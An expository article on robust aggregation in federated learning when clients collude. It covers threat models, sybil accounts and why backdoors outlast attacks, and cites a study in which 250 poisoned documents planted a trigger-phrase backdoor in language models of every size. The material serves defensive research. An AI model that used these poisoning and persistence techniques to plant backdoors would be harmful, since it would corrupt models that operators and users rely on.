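# Robust aggregation of updates from many clients when some of them collude

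## Clients, updates and a group that pushes together

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, for instance on phones or in hospitals. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data and sends a central server an update, which is a vector of numbers that describes how the model should change. The server combines the updates using an aggregation rule, which in the simplest systems is an average, and applies the result to the model. An average gives every client some influence on the result, including clients that somebody has tampered with. Robust aggregation is the search for rules that limit this influence, which is particularly hard when a group of clients sends updates that all push the model the same way.

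### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues designed at Google for mobile phones and described in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each of these clients makes one or more passes over its local data and adjusts the model by gradient descent, taking small steps that reduce the loss (a measure of the model's error) on those data. The server then averages the resulting models, weighting each client by its number of training examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round. If every client took just one step on all its data, this would be ordinary gradient descent spread over many machines. Clients do more local work than that because phones have spare computing power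 but slow connections, and the extra work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values. The average performed better than either network when both had started from the same values. Federated averaging gives clients the same starting values by restarting them all from a shared model each round.

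Suppose n clients send an update in a round and f of them belong to the colluding group, so the group's share is α = f/n. Let w be the current model and u₁, …, uₙ the updates. Plain averaging then produces the new model w + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n. Equal weights are a simplification, but a defensible one, because a dishonest client can easily inflate its count of training examples, as Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) point out in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*.

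The running example has 20 clients, of which 4 collude, so n = 20, f = 4 and α = 0.2. The other 16 are benign, which means they follow the training procedure on their own unaltered data. A fifth is a conventional figure, and *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) gives about 20% as the share that a successful attack typically needs. At that share, an attacker would have to break into 4 of 20 hospitals, or 200,000 of a million phones.

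### Faults, lone attackers and groups

Many bad updates occur without an attacker. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists bugs in the code that prepares the data, low-resolution cameras, labels that users enter by accident and distortion in the network. It describes these faults as potentially more common than attacks and generally less damaging.

Colluding clients can move the model further than randomly faulty ones, partly because they all push in the same direction. Suppose the server averages updates from 20 clients, and four faulty ones each add an error of length s in an independent random direction. The errors partly cancel, so their sum has a typical length of s√4 = 2s, and the model moves by 2s/20 = 0.1s. Four colluding clients that each add an error of length s in the same direction move it by 0.2s. This advantage grows as √f, where f is the number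 of bad clients, so in a larger system 100 colluding clients would move the model ten times as far as 100 randomly faulty ones. Accidental errors can also share a direction, as they would if a bug inverted every image on one make of phone. The server would then have trouble distinguishing the bug from collusion.

Attackers who work alone, each with a different aim, are closer to random faults because nothing aligns their updates. Attackers who share an aim tend to produce updates that line up, even if they never communicate. Mouri and colleagues call an attack non-collusive when the attackers exchange no information while producing their updates, and their example is malware that gives every infected phone the same objective. An aggregation rule has only the vectors to work with, so it makes sense to define a colluding (or "aligned") group as f clients whose updates push in a common direction,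 whether or not they communicate.

According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, attackers who communicate can make their updates more effective and harder to detect, and they can coordinate across rounds as well as within one, with earlier participants informing later ones. A more recent survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), also includes collusion between a client and the server. Work on aggregation rules reasonably excludes this case, because a dishonest server could ignore its own rule.

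### What the attackers know and control

There is little dispute about what an attacker controls. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) assumes that an attacker who has taken over a client controls its data, its training procedure and the update it sends, and can change all of these from round to round. The attacker does not control the aggregation rule or the benign clients' training.

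Researchers disagree more about what to assume the attackers know. Every client receives the current model, so the attackers have it too, and Fung and colleagues note that the change from one model to the next reveals the average update. They assume that the attackers can't see individual benign updates, but proofs usually assume that they can. For example, *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) allows misbehaving clients to see everything that passes between the benign clients and the server.

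*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues that attack studies typically assume that the attacker can see benign updates, that a high percentage of clients are malicious and that the set of participants is fixed, conditions that real systems rarely meet. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, two of them at Google Research, had already called for threat models that fit production systems. The criticism applies strongly to phones, where an attacker with one device among hundreds of millions might take part once or never. It applies less to 20 hospitals that all take part in every round, although Mouri and colleagues doubt that anyone could breach several such institutions and coordinate them without detection.

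Assuming that attackers see everything does not weaken a guarantee, because a theorem that holds against such attackers also holds against attackers who see less. The assumption is a problem in experiments, where an all-seeing attacker may do far more damage than a real one could.

### Poisoned data and arbitrary vectors

A client that poisons its data runs the prescribed training procedure on altered examples, so its update is still a gradient, or a sum of gradients, of the training loss on some dataset. A Byzantine client (the name comes from the study of faults in distributed computing) may send any vector.

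An attacker who can send any update seems much more dangerous than one who can only poison data, because it can react to what happens during training. However, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that such updates are more likely to look suspicious. A client with poisoned data can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it did the computation correctly. Where there is no agreed ground truth, as in content moderation, it can also insist that the data are honest.

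Proofs assume Byzantine clients because that case covers all the others. Whether a client alters its data, has a broken camera or colludes with a group, the server receives a vector that a Byzantine client could also have sent. A bound that holds for any f vectors therefore holds against any attack by f clients, including attacks not yet invented. The drawback is that such a bound is pessimistic. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* says that the Byzantine model may be too strong for data poisoning, and that a rule tailored to poisoned data might do better.

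In one experiment with plain averaging, sending altered models was a much stronger attack than poisoning data alone. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word predictor with 80,000 clients and found that 8 clients sending altered models could make a planted behaviour work 50% of the time. With poisoned data alone, it took 400 clients to reach the same rate.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that data poisoning and gradient attacks are equivalent for a family of systems that learn a personalised model for each user, provided that the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) and the malicious gradients converge over time. Under these conditions, poisoned data can produce a model arbitrarily close to any that the gradient attack can produce. Boudou and colleagues object that this analysis covers only non-robust training and does not carry over to robust rules. They argue that,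 with a robust rule, the two threats permit similar guarantees on the training loss but different ones on unseen data.

Their evidence concerns uniform stability, which measures how much the loss on any example can change when one benign training example changes. Less stability means a weaker guarantee on new data. For convex losses and one aggregation rule with optimal guarantees on the training loss, poisoned data adds a term of order f/(n − f) to this sensitivity, while Byzantine clients add at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) once f reaches n/3. The running example, with f = 4 and n = 20, is below that threshold. Its poisoned-data term is 4/16 = 0.25, and its Byzantine term is at most of order √(4/16) = 0.5, though nobody has shown that this upper bound is tight. In a simulation with 15 clients, Boudou and colleagues found that Byzantine clients also did more damage than poisoned data when f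 was below n/3, but they leave open whether the gap is more than a constant factor.

### Wrecking the model or planting one behaviour

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse overall or stop training from converging. A targeted attack is meant to change the model's behaviour on particular inputs without affecting the rest. It is called a backdoor if the planted behaviour appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor might label cars with a racing stripe as birds but handle every other picture normally. Backdoors can persist for many training rounds after the attack ends.

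*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* places untargeted and targeted attacks on a continuum, on which an attack that spoils the model for everyone except a small subset of clients already resembles a targeted one. The distinction still matters in practice. The survey notes that a targeted attack may need fewer clients, and that defences against untargeted attacks often fail to stop it.

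Researchers disagree about whether untargeted attacks or backdoors are the greater concern. Shejwalkar and colleagues focus on untargeted attacks because they consider them highly relevant to production systems, and Mouri and colleagues call them the more severe threat because they can cripple a model entirely. But an operator can notice a crippled model and decline to release it, while a model with a backdoor may pass every accuracy test and go into use.

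### One attacker, many clients

So far f has counted clients, but one attacker can register as many clients, without needing a separate device for each. These fake identities are called sybils, and they can be easy to create. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *FLCert* that one powerful computer can simulate many smartphones. As an indication of scale outside federated learning, Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

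Fung and colleagues tested an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits trained by ten benign clients, each holding images of a single digit. They added one or two fake clients whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s. The finished model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one fake client and 96.2% with two. Two fake clients made up only a sixth of the twelve clients, but they outnumbered the benign clients holding 1s by two to one, since there was only one. When clients' data differ, α can badly understate a group's influence on the predictions it is trying to change.

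Registration also determines whether a guarantee applies. If there are 16 benign clients, an attacker with 4 accounts controls a fifth of all clients, and one with 16 accounts controls half. Boudou and colleagues recall that when attackers control half or more, no algorithm can in general guarantee a low loss on the benign clients' data. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to create, though Fung and colleagues assume that their attacker can get past them. Any theorem that assumes at most f clients are Byzantine therefore relies on whoever controls registration to enforce that limit.

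### Three measures of residual influence

Whatever effect the group still has after aggregation is its residual influence, and there are three places to measure it.

The group's effect on the aggregate is measured by the distance between the aggregation rule's output and the average of the benign updates in the same round. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines its robustness coefficient as the worst-case square of this distance divided by the variance of the benign updates. The effect on the loss is measured by how far the trained model's loss on the benign clients' data exceeds the lowest value any model could reach. The effect on predictions is the set of inputs for which the model's answer differs from the one it would have given without the group. A prediction is certified if it provably stays the same whatever a stated number of clients send.

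A value can be small on one of these scales and large on another. An error of 0.01 in a single aggregate is negligible, but if it recurs in the same direction for 1,000 rounds and nothing pulls the model back, the model moves by 10. Conversely, later benign updates can undo a large error from one round.

A large change in loss can also leave a prediction unchanged, while a small one can flip it. Suppose a classifier has two labels and uses the usual logarithmic loss. If its probability for the correct label drops from 99% to 60%, the loss on that input rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the answer stays the same. If the probability drops from 51% to 49%, the loss rises only from 0.67 to 0.71, but the answer becomes wrong. Averaging over many inputs can further obscure large changes on a few of them. In the digit experiment of Fung and colleagues, two fake clients reduced accuracy on 1s from 96.5%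 to zero, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. If the attack had targeted one input in a thousand instead of a whole digit, the overall error rate would have risen by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the targeted inputs never occur in the benign clients' data, the loss on those data need not change at all.

Cao and colleagues' main objection to Byzantine-robust rules is that they can bound how far colluding clients shift the model's parameters, but this does not guarantee that any particular predicted label stays the same.

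## How benign updates dilute the group under plain averaging

Under plain averaging, the colluding group pulls on the model in exact proportion to its share. Write m for the mean of the benign updates in a round and g for the mean of the group's updates. Since the group makes up a share α of the clients, the server's average is

(1 − α)m + αg = m + α(g − m).

Without the group, the average would have been m, so the group shifts the result by α(g − m), its share times the gap between the two means. In the running example, 4 of the 20 clients collude, so the model ends the round a fifth of the way from where the benign clients alone would have taken it to where the group alone would have.

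The gap is measured from the benign mean, not from zero. If the benign mean has length 1 and the group sends updates of the same length in the opposite direction, the gap is 2 and the shift is 0.4. The model then makes 60% of the progress it would have made without the group.

Extra clients dilute the group only if they are benign. Going from 16 benign clients to 36 reduces the group's share from 4/20 to 4/40 and halves the shift. Doubling the whole system, so that 8 of 40 clients collude, leaves both the share and the shift unchanged.

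### Agreement and size

Random errors partly cancel, so four faulty clients out of 20 move the average half as far as four colluding ones. In general, f errors of length 1 among n clients move the average by about √f/n if their directions are random and by f/n if they all point the same way. With 100 bad clients out of 1,000, the shifts are 0.01 and 0.1. If the share of bad clients stays constant as the system grows, the shift from random errors shrinks toward zero, while the shift from colluding clients stays the same.

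Even weak agreement has this effect when the group is large. If ρ is the average cosine between pairs of updates (0 for perpendicular vectors, 1 for identical directions), the f updates add up to a vector of length √(f + f(f − 1)ρ). For 100 clients out of 1,000 with ρ = 0.1, the average moves by 0.033, more than three times the shift from random errors.

Dilution by benign updates assumes that all updates have similar lengths, which plain averaging does not enforce. Each of 20 clients has a weight of 1/20, so one client that sends an update 20 times the normal length moves the average as far as if all 20 had sent that update at normal length. A long enough update can cancel any dilution factor, so a group's small share of the clients does not guarantee a small influence unless the server also limits the length of updates.

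Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated this on an image classifier and a word predictor, with the server giving each update a weight of one hundredth. In a single round, one attacker-controlled client raised backdoor accuracy (the fraction of triggering inputs that get the attacker's answer) to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the ordinary task. Poisoned data alone did not plant the backdoor in one round.

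In the paper's comparison over many rounds, 8 of 80,000 clients sending altered models matched a much larger number with poisoned data. That number is 400 in the introduction but 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in the results section. Altered models were thus between 50 and 250 times as effective per client. For the image classifier, 1% of clients sending altered models matched 20% with poisoned data. Dilution worked fairly well against clients that only poisoned their data, since they needed a substantial share of the group to have much effect.

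### Many rounds on a quadratic loss

The shift in one round would matter little if later rounds always undid it. A simple model shows when they do.

Describe the trained model by one number, w. The benign clients' loss is lowest at w = 0 and the group wants w = 1. Let the benign loss be (a/2)w² and the group's loss (b/2)(w − 1)². The constants a and b are curvatures, which set how steeply each loss rises as w moves away from its minimum. If every client takes one gradient step per round with learning rate η, a benign client sends −ηaw and a colluding client sends ηb(1 − w). The new value of w after averaging is

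w − η(1 − α)aw + ηαb(1 − w).

The model stops moving when the two pulls balance, which happens at

w = αb / ((1 − α)a + αb).

With a = b = 1 and α = 0.2, the model settles 20% of the way to the group's target, so dilution works as well over many rounds as it does in one. With a = 0.05 and the same b and α, it settles 83% of the way. Benign clients still outnumber the group four to one, but each benign client's update is a twentieth the size of a colluding client's when both are equally far from their own optima.

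After the group leaves, only benign updates move the model, and the group's remaining effect is multiplied by 1 − ηa each round. When benign curvature is low, the model therefore moves further towards the group's target and returns more slowly once the group has left. The table uses b = 1 and η = 0.1.

| Benign curvature a | Where the model settles, α = 0.2 | Where the model settles, α = 0.02 | Rounds for the effect to halve after the group leaves |
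|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 83% | 29% | about 138 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | never |

In the bottom row, the benign data do not constrain w, so the group's share affects how long the model takes to reach its final position but not what that position is. A group with 20% of the clients moves the model halfway there in about 35 rounds, and a group with 2% takes about 350.

Directions like this are plausible in large neural networks. *f-FUM* (2026), a paper on removing the influence of particular data from a federated model, notes that the smallest curvature can be zero in heavily overparameterised networks. In the word predictor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, about 94% of the weights are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, and a client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own data. If the attacker's trigger sentence is rare, hardly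 any benign client changes the weights behind it. A flat direction helps the group only if it still affects the model's output on the inputs the group cares about, so a must be small while b is not. A backdoor on unusual inputs fits that description well, but an attempt to wreck the model's general accuracy doesn't, because the benign data directly counteract it.

A real network has millions of directions, each with its own curvature. If the benign loss and the group's loss curve along the same axes, the formula applies to each axis separately. The group's effect then vanishes within a few rounds in high-curvature directions but lasts longer in flat ones, so the total effect should fall quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

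The model assumes that colluding clients follow the gradient of their own loss, which describes training on poisoned data better than it describes sending arbitrary vectors. It also assumes that the loss is quadratic. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses the same approximation to explain why networks forget earlier training, and warns that further training may move a network so far that curvature no longer determines how much it forgets. The percentages in the table are therefore illustrations, but they support the useful qualitative prediction that dilution fails in directions that benign data barely constrain.

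### How long planted behaviour lasts

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a single weight to explain why a backdoor usually fades after the attackers leave. Suppose the attacker's model differs from the shared one only in that weight. In every later round, a benign client may push the weight back, so the chance that the attacker's value survives falls over time. It falls much more slowly for weights that benign clients seldom change, and there are many of those, because most of the length of a typical benign update lies in a few coordinates.

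Their experiments support this. They trained a word predictor with 8,000 clients, 10 of them in each round, and counted the rounds for which backdoor accuracy stayed above 50% after the attacker left. An ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds, and one stored mainly in rarely changed weights lasted 67. With 100 clients in each round, the figures were 56 and 154. If the backdoors in each pair started out equally strong, then under the quadratic model the benign curvature was about six times lower for the longer-lasting backdoor in the first pair and about three times lower in the second. The server did limit the size of updates, but Zhang and colleagues chose a limit that did not slow normal training.

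The ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds when its trigger was a single common word and 78 rounds when the trigger was three words. Benign clients use common words all the time, so their updates keep changing the weights involved. The backdoor in rarely changed weights lasted about as long with one word (122 rounds) as with three (123 rounds).

Zhang and colleagues also found that the more durable backdoors had lower curvature. But they measured the curvature of the attacker's loss, which is b in the quadratic model, whereas the speed of decay depends on a. A low b means that the backdoor still works after the model has moved some distance from the attacker's target. This is a second way for a backdoor to persist, but b does not determine how fast the benign clients move the model.

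Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the same dependence on what benign clients' data contain. A backdoor triggered by green cars faded faster than one triggered by a striped wall behind the car. They suspect this is because green cars are closer to the benign clients' images. Backdoors inserted in the earliest rounds also disappeared quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last a long time. Early in training, the benign clients are all learning the same common patterns, and their combined update is large. Later, their updates mostly reflect peculiarities of their own data and cancel out in the average. The quadratic model captures part of this, since the benign pull fades as the model nears the benign optimum, but it does not account for the possibility that the network is still learning common patterns when the attack happens.

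One result from Bagdasaryan and colleagues contradicts the quadratic-loss model, which allows only a steady decline in backdoor accuracy after the attack. In their image classifier, backdoor accuracy dropped and then rose again without further help from the attacker. They attribute the rebound to the irregular shape of the real loss, on which the benign clients first moved away from the attacker's solution and then converged on another one that also contained the backdoor.

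More recent backdoors have lasted far longer. *SPA* (2025) reports success rates over 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack by three malicious clients, with no defence on the server. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after round 400 and the backdoor remained stable for over 1,000 more rounds, while older types declined gradually. That test used FLAME, a defence that clusters updates and adds noise, so it does not measure plain averaging, though a defence would probably shorten a backdoor's life.

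Both papers explain persistence by what amounts to low benign curvature. According to *SPA*, older backdoors fade because benign gradients dilute their abnormal ones, while its own backdoor adds features that do not conflict with what the benign clients are learning. However, each paper introduces an attack and measures the persistence of that attack, so the figures show how long a backdoor can last and shouldn't be taken as typical. Round counts also aren't directly comparable across studies, because the amount of benign training per round varies.

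In *STAIN-FL* (August 2026), Kaur, Mohan and colleagues trained a detector of crimes and accidents in surveillance video with four clients, one of which taught it to treat such events as normal in dim light. They followed the model for more than 900 rounds after the attack. Under plain averaging, when the attacker had taken part only intermittently, backdoor accuracy was above 50% in 2 or 3 of the later rounds, above 40% in 13 to 19, above 30% in 110 to 169, and above 25% in 336 on average. A mixture of steep and flat directions would produce this fast drop followed by a long tail.

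The tail is weaker evidence than it looks. Kaur and colleagues count a dim-light crime as a backdoor success whenever the detector calls it normal, but a detector that nobody had attacked would also miss some crimes in the dark. Their thresholds don't subtract these ordinary errors, so a floor near 20% or 25% may have little to do with the attack. They also report that backdoor accuracy took 120 rounds on average to settle below 25%. That fits with the figure of 336 only if accuracy kept crossing the threshold afterwards, so the 336 rounds can't have been one unbroken stretch. The compromised client was also one of only four and held 38% of the clients' videos, a much larger share than most attackers could hope for.

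Kaur and colleagues conclude that an intermittent attack leaves a more persistent backdoor than a continuous one. Their mean results support this under plain averaging (120 rounds to settle for the intermittent attack, 82 for the continuous one). The order reverses under FedProx, a variant that keeps each client's model close to the shared one (119 rounds for the intermittent attack, 136 for the continuous one). The claim about schedules therefore looks doubtful, though the general point that backdoors outlast attacks looks solid.

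The benign clients' training settings also affect dilution. In the quadratic model, a client that takes k steps per round instead of one multiplies the group's effect by (1 − ηa)^k instead of (1 − ηa). Cutting the benign clients' batch size (the number of examples per step) from 128 to 32 gives them four times as many steps per pass over their data. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that this change lowered backdoor accuracy by between 4 and 45 percentage points, depending on the attack, which is consistent with the model. Benign momentum, the portion of earlier steps that a client carries over into the next one, also substantially affected how long backdoors lasted. An operator controls these settings, so it can strengthen dilution somewhat without changing the aggregation rule.

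### A count instead of a share

The one-round formula contains only the group's share, but the share alone may not describe a whole training run. The strongest evidence for this comes from outside federated learning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

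The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but it failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, about 22 times less. If the share decided the outcome, the largest model should have been far better protected. In the quadratic model, for example, a small group moves the result by roughly αb/a, so cutting the share α by a factor of 22 should cut the effect by the same factor.

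Larger models may learn more from each example, which could have offset the extra dilution. Souly and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but it can't fully explain the result, because the backdoor was also about equally effective when they held model size constant and varied the amount of text. They did this with the two smaller sizes, training each on half and on double the usual amount. In another experiment, they gave fully poisoned batches to checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter model taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of training. Four poisoned batches were enough for a strong backdoor at each checkpoint, however much clean text the model had already seen. They saw much the same pattern when fine-tuning finished models.

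The quadratic model can accommodate a constant count if benign curvature is close to zero. Suppose that training takes T steps, that each step averages the gradients of B documents, and that N of the TB documents are poisoned. The share is α = N/(TB). With a = 0, each step moves the model by about ηαb towards the attacker's target as long as the target is still far away, so the whole run moves it by about

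ηαbT = ηbN/B.

T cancels out, leaving only the number of poisoned documents and the batch size. More clean text makes the poisoned documents rarer, but it also adds steps in which they can affect the model, and these two effects offset each other.

This derivation doesn't account for Souly and colleagues' observation that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when more of them were packed into each batch. They hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of consecutive learning steps on poisoned data, so several examples in one step count for less than the same number spread across several steps. They leave this for further work and doubt that it matters for realistic attacks, in which poisoned documents would rarely share a batch.

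*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds a similar division between share and count in a simplified setting where each training example affects just one coordinate of the model. If there are many examples per coordinate, every coordinate receives clean and poisoned examples in nearly the same proportion, so the overall share of poison is accurate for each one. If there are about as many coordinates as examples and poison is rare, most coordinates receive no poison and a few receive one poisoned example. Those few have only a handful of clean examples to dilute it, so the overall share badly understates its weight there.

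Clean data still have an effect even when the count is nearly constant. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor weakened slowly. In a model poisoned with five batches near the end of training, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. A single quadratic direction would give exponential decay, but a mixture of directions with widely different curvatures can approximate logarithmic decay. The type of clean data mattered more than the amount. One backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and brief training on German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. In the quadratic model, those examples gave the benign loss a steep slope in a direction where ordinary text had left it nearly flat.

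We can't conclude that 250 clients, or any other constant number, can plant a backdoor in a federated system of any size, because colluding clients differ from poisoned documents. A poisoned document is one example in one training step. The developer computes its gradient, so the attacker can't send an extra-long update, and the document is usually gone after that step. A colluding client sends a whole update vector and can take part in later rounds. In the running example, where every client takes part in every round, the 4 colluding clients send 400 updates in 100 rounds and 4,000 in 1,000 rounds. The number of malicious updates grows for as long as training continues, although their share stays at 20%. A small number of malicious updates can still be enough. In the largest experiment of Zhang and colleagues, 150 of 300,000 updates came from compromised devices, and the more durable backdoor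 outlasted the attack by 154 rounds.

"More clean data" also means different things in the two settings. Souly and colleagues mostly added clean steps, which corresponds to running more benign rounds. Adding benign clients to each round corresponds to increasing the batch size B, and the result of the calculation above still depends on B. In that case, reducing the colluding group's share still weakens the attack somewhat. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that attacks using only poisoned data became much less effective as more clients took part in each round.

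## A common measure of robustness and the error no rule can avoid

Plain averaging puts no limit on a colluding group's influence, since even one client can send an update large enough to outweigh all the others. Other aggregation rules limit this influence, but they work in such different ways that their guarantees are hard to compare. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed a common measure called (f, κ)-robustness, which Bareilles and colleagues describe as the currently accepted one.

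### The definition

Take any n updates x₁, …, xₙ and any subset S containing n − f of them. Let m be the subset's mean and V its variance, meaning the average squared distance of its members from m. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − m‖² ≤ κV

for every possible set of updates and every such subset. The robustness coefficient κ is better when it is smaller. Taking square roots, the aggregate lies within √κ standard deviations of the subset's mean. With κ = 1, for example, the error can be about as large as the typical distance between a benign update and the benign mean.

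The allowed error depends on V because colluding updates are harder to tell apart from benign ones when the benign ones differ more. If the benign updates are all identical, V is zero and the rule must return their common value, whatever the other f clients send. Plain averaging fails this requirement. When 16 benign clients send 0 and 4 colluding clients send 1, it returns 0.2, so no finite κ is large enough.

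The condition has to hold for every subset because the server can't tell which clients are benign. There are 4,845 ways to choose 16 clients out of 20, and any of these sets could be the benign one. A single output must be close enough to the mean of every set, so the guarantee applies to the true benign set, whichever one it is.

Two earlier definitions compared the error with distances between pairs of benign updates. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues used the largest such distance in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022). *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) used an upper bound on the expected squared distance. Allouah and colleagues proved that (f, κ)-robustness implies both definitions. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) gives a formula for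 converting κ to a variant of the second.

### Why κ cannot be zero

Allouah and colleagues prove that every rule has some unavoidable error, using an example in which each update is a single number. In the running example, suppose 16 clients send 0 and 4 send 1.

If the 4 clients that sent 1 are the colluding group, the benign updates are all 0 and have zero variance, so a robust rule must return 0.

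But the 4 clients that sent 1 might be benign, with the colluding group among the 16 that sent 0. The benign set then consists of 12 zeros and 4 ones, with mean 0.25 and variance 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The server has received the same 20 numbers as before, so the rule must return 0 again, and its squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625. The definition allows this only if κ is at least 0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3.

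The same argument works for any n and f. The ones make up a fraction p = f/(n − f) of the benign set in the second case, so the squared error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives

κ ≥ p/(1 − p) = f/(n − 2f).

If α is the fraction of clients that collude, the bound is α/(1 − 2α). The bound is therefore the same for 40 colluding clients out of 200 as for 4 out of 20.

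| Colluding clients out of 20 | Lower bound on κ | Worst-case error is at least (in benign standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 2.12 |
| 10 | no finite κ | no limit |

The bound grows without limit as f approaches n/2. As it does, the ones in the second case make up nearly the whole benign set, so the benign mean approaches 1 and the variance approaches zero, but the rule still returns 0. With 10 zeros and 10 ones, either group could be the entire benign set, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1, which is impossible. Half is therefore the breakdown point, the share of Byzantine clients at which no guarantee is possible.

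The benign mean could be either 0 or 0.25, so any output is at least 0.125 away from one of the two possible values. Returning a value between them would therefore not remove the error, even under a more lenient definition. Under this definition, a rule can't return such a value at all, because no error is allowed when the benign updates agree.

The proof assumes that the server has only the updates to go on. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, point out that methods which score clients using trusted data on the server fall outside this framework. The server might use such data to check whether the ones improve the model, though they add that servers often have no clean dataset. The proof also assumes that the server knows f. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) extends the proof to a server that has the wrong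 value of f.

### Colluders and benign minorities

Suppose that 4 of the 20 hospitals treat patients with a rare disease, and their updates all push the model towards recognising it. An aggregation rule cannot distinguish them from a colluding group, so a rule that protects the model from 4 colluding clients must sometimes ignore 4 honest hospitals.

Real updates are never identical, so a rule doesn't have to ignore the minority completely. Suppose the other 16 updates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the 4 unusual hospitals send 1. A rule with κ = 1 must return a value within 0.1 of 0. Plain averaging would return 0.2, so the 4 hospitals lose at least half of their influence even if nobody is colluding.

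Colluding clients can exploit this by blending in with the majority. In the second case of the proof, they send 0 like most benign clients, which makes the benign clients that sent 1 look like outliers. If more than a third of all clients collude, these apparent outliers can even be most of the benign clients. For example, if 8 of 20 clients collude and send 0, along with 4 benign clients, a robust rule must return 0 although the other 8 benign clients sent 1.

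*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* describes an attack in which every colluding client copies the same benign client. The attack reduced the accuracy of robust rules when clients had different data, but not when their data were alike. This is consistent with the bound, since the unavoidable error is proportional to the standard deviation of the benign updates.

The evidence on how much damage imitation does is mixed. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 clients whose data differed greatly. Four of the clients were Byzantine. Imitation was the mildest or second mildest of five attacks against each of the four basic rules they tested. Even so, with the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, imitation cut the best accuracy to 64%, compared with 98% for averaging without attackers. In *A Weighted Loss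 Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), a version that imitates a benign outlier was often the most damaging of five attacks. The choice of client to imitate probably explains part of the difference.

Robust rules also reduce the influence of unusual clients when there is no attack. According to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), Touat and colleagues showed that standard robust methods may filter out benign clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups.

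The clients that lose influence aren't always small, however. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured the influence of individual hospitals in real medical datasets with no attackers present. In a heart-disease dataset, the smallest of four hospitals, with 30 training patients, had between 49% and 66% of an equal share of influence under the unweighted robust rules. In a skin-lesion dataset, the coordinate-wise median gave the largest of six centres 48% of an equal share, although it held more than half of the training images, and gave the smallest over 150%. Influence depended mainly on how far a hospital's updates lay from the others, and a large hospital's updates can also lie far from the rest.

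The effect on accuracy also varied. Compared with an unweighted average, the median lowered accuracy on skin lesions from 49.6% to 44.3% but raised it on heart disease from 70.9% to 72.8%. Malkani used simple models and at most six hospitals, so these figures may not apply to large systems. They do show that using a robust rule in every round can lower accuracy even when no client attacks.

### The smallest valid coefficient

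A rule that satisfies the definition with κ = 5 also satisfies it with κ = 50. A published coefficient therefore depends partly on how good the rule is and partly on how good the proof is. Bareilles and colleagues remove this ambiguity by defining κ* as the least upper bound of

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − m‖² / V

over all possible updates and all subsets of n − f clients. They exclude cases where the subset's updates are identical and the rule returns their common value, since the ratio would then be 0/0. Each rule has just one κ*, which is infinite if the rule isn't robust.

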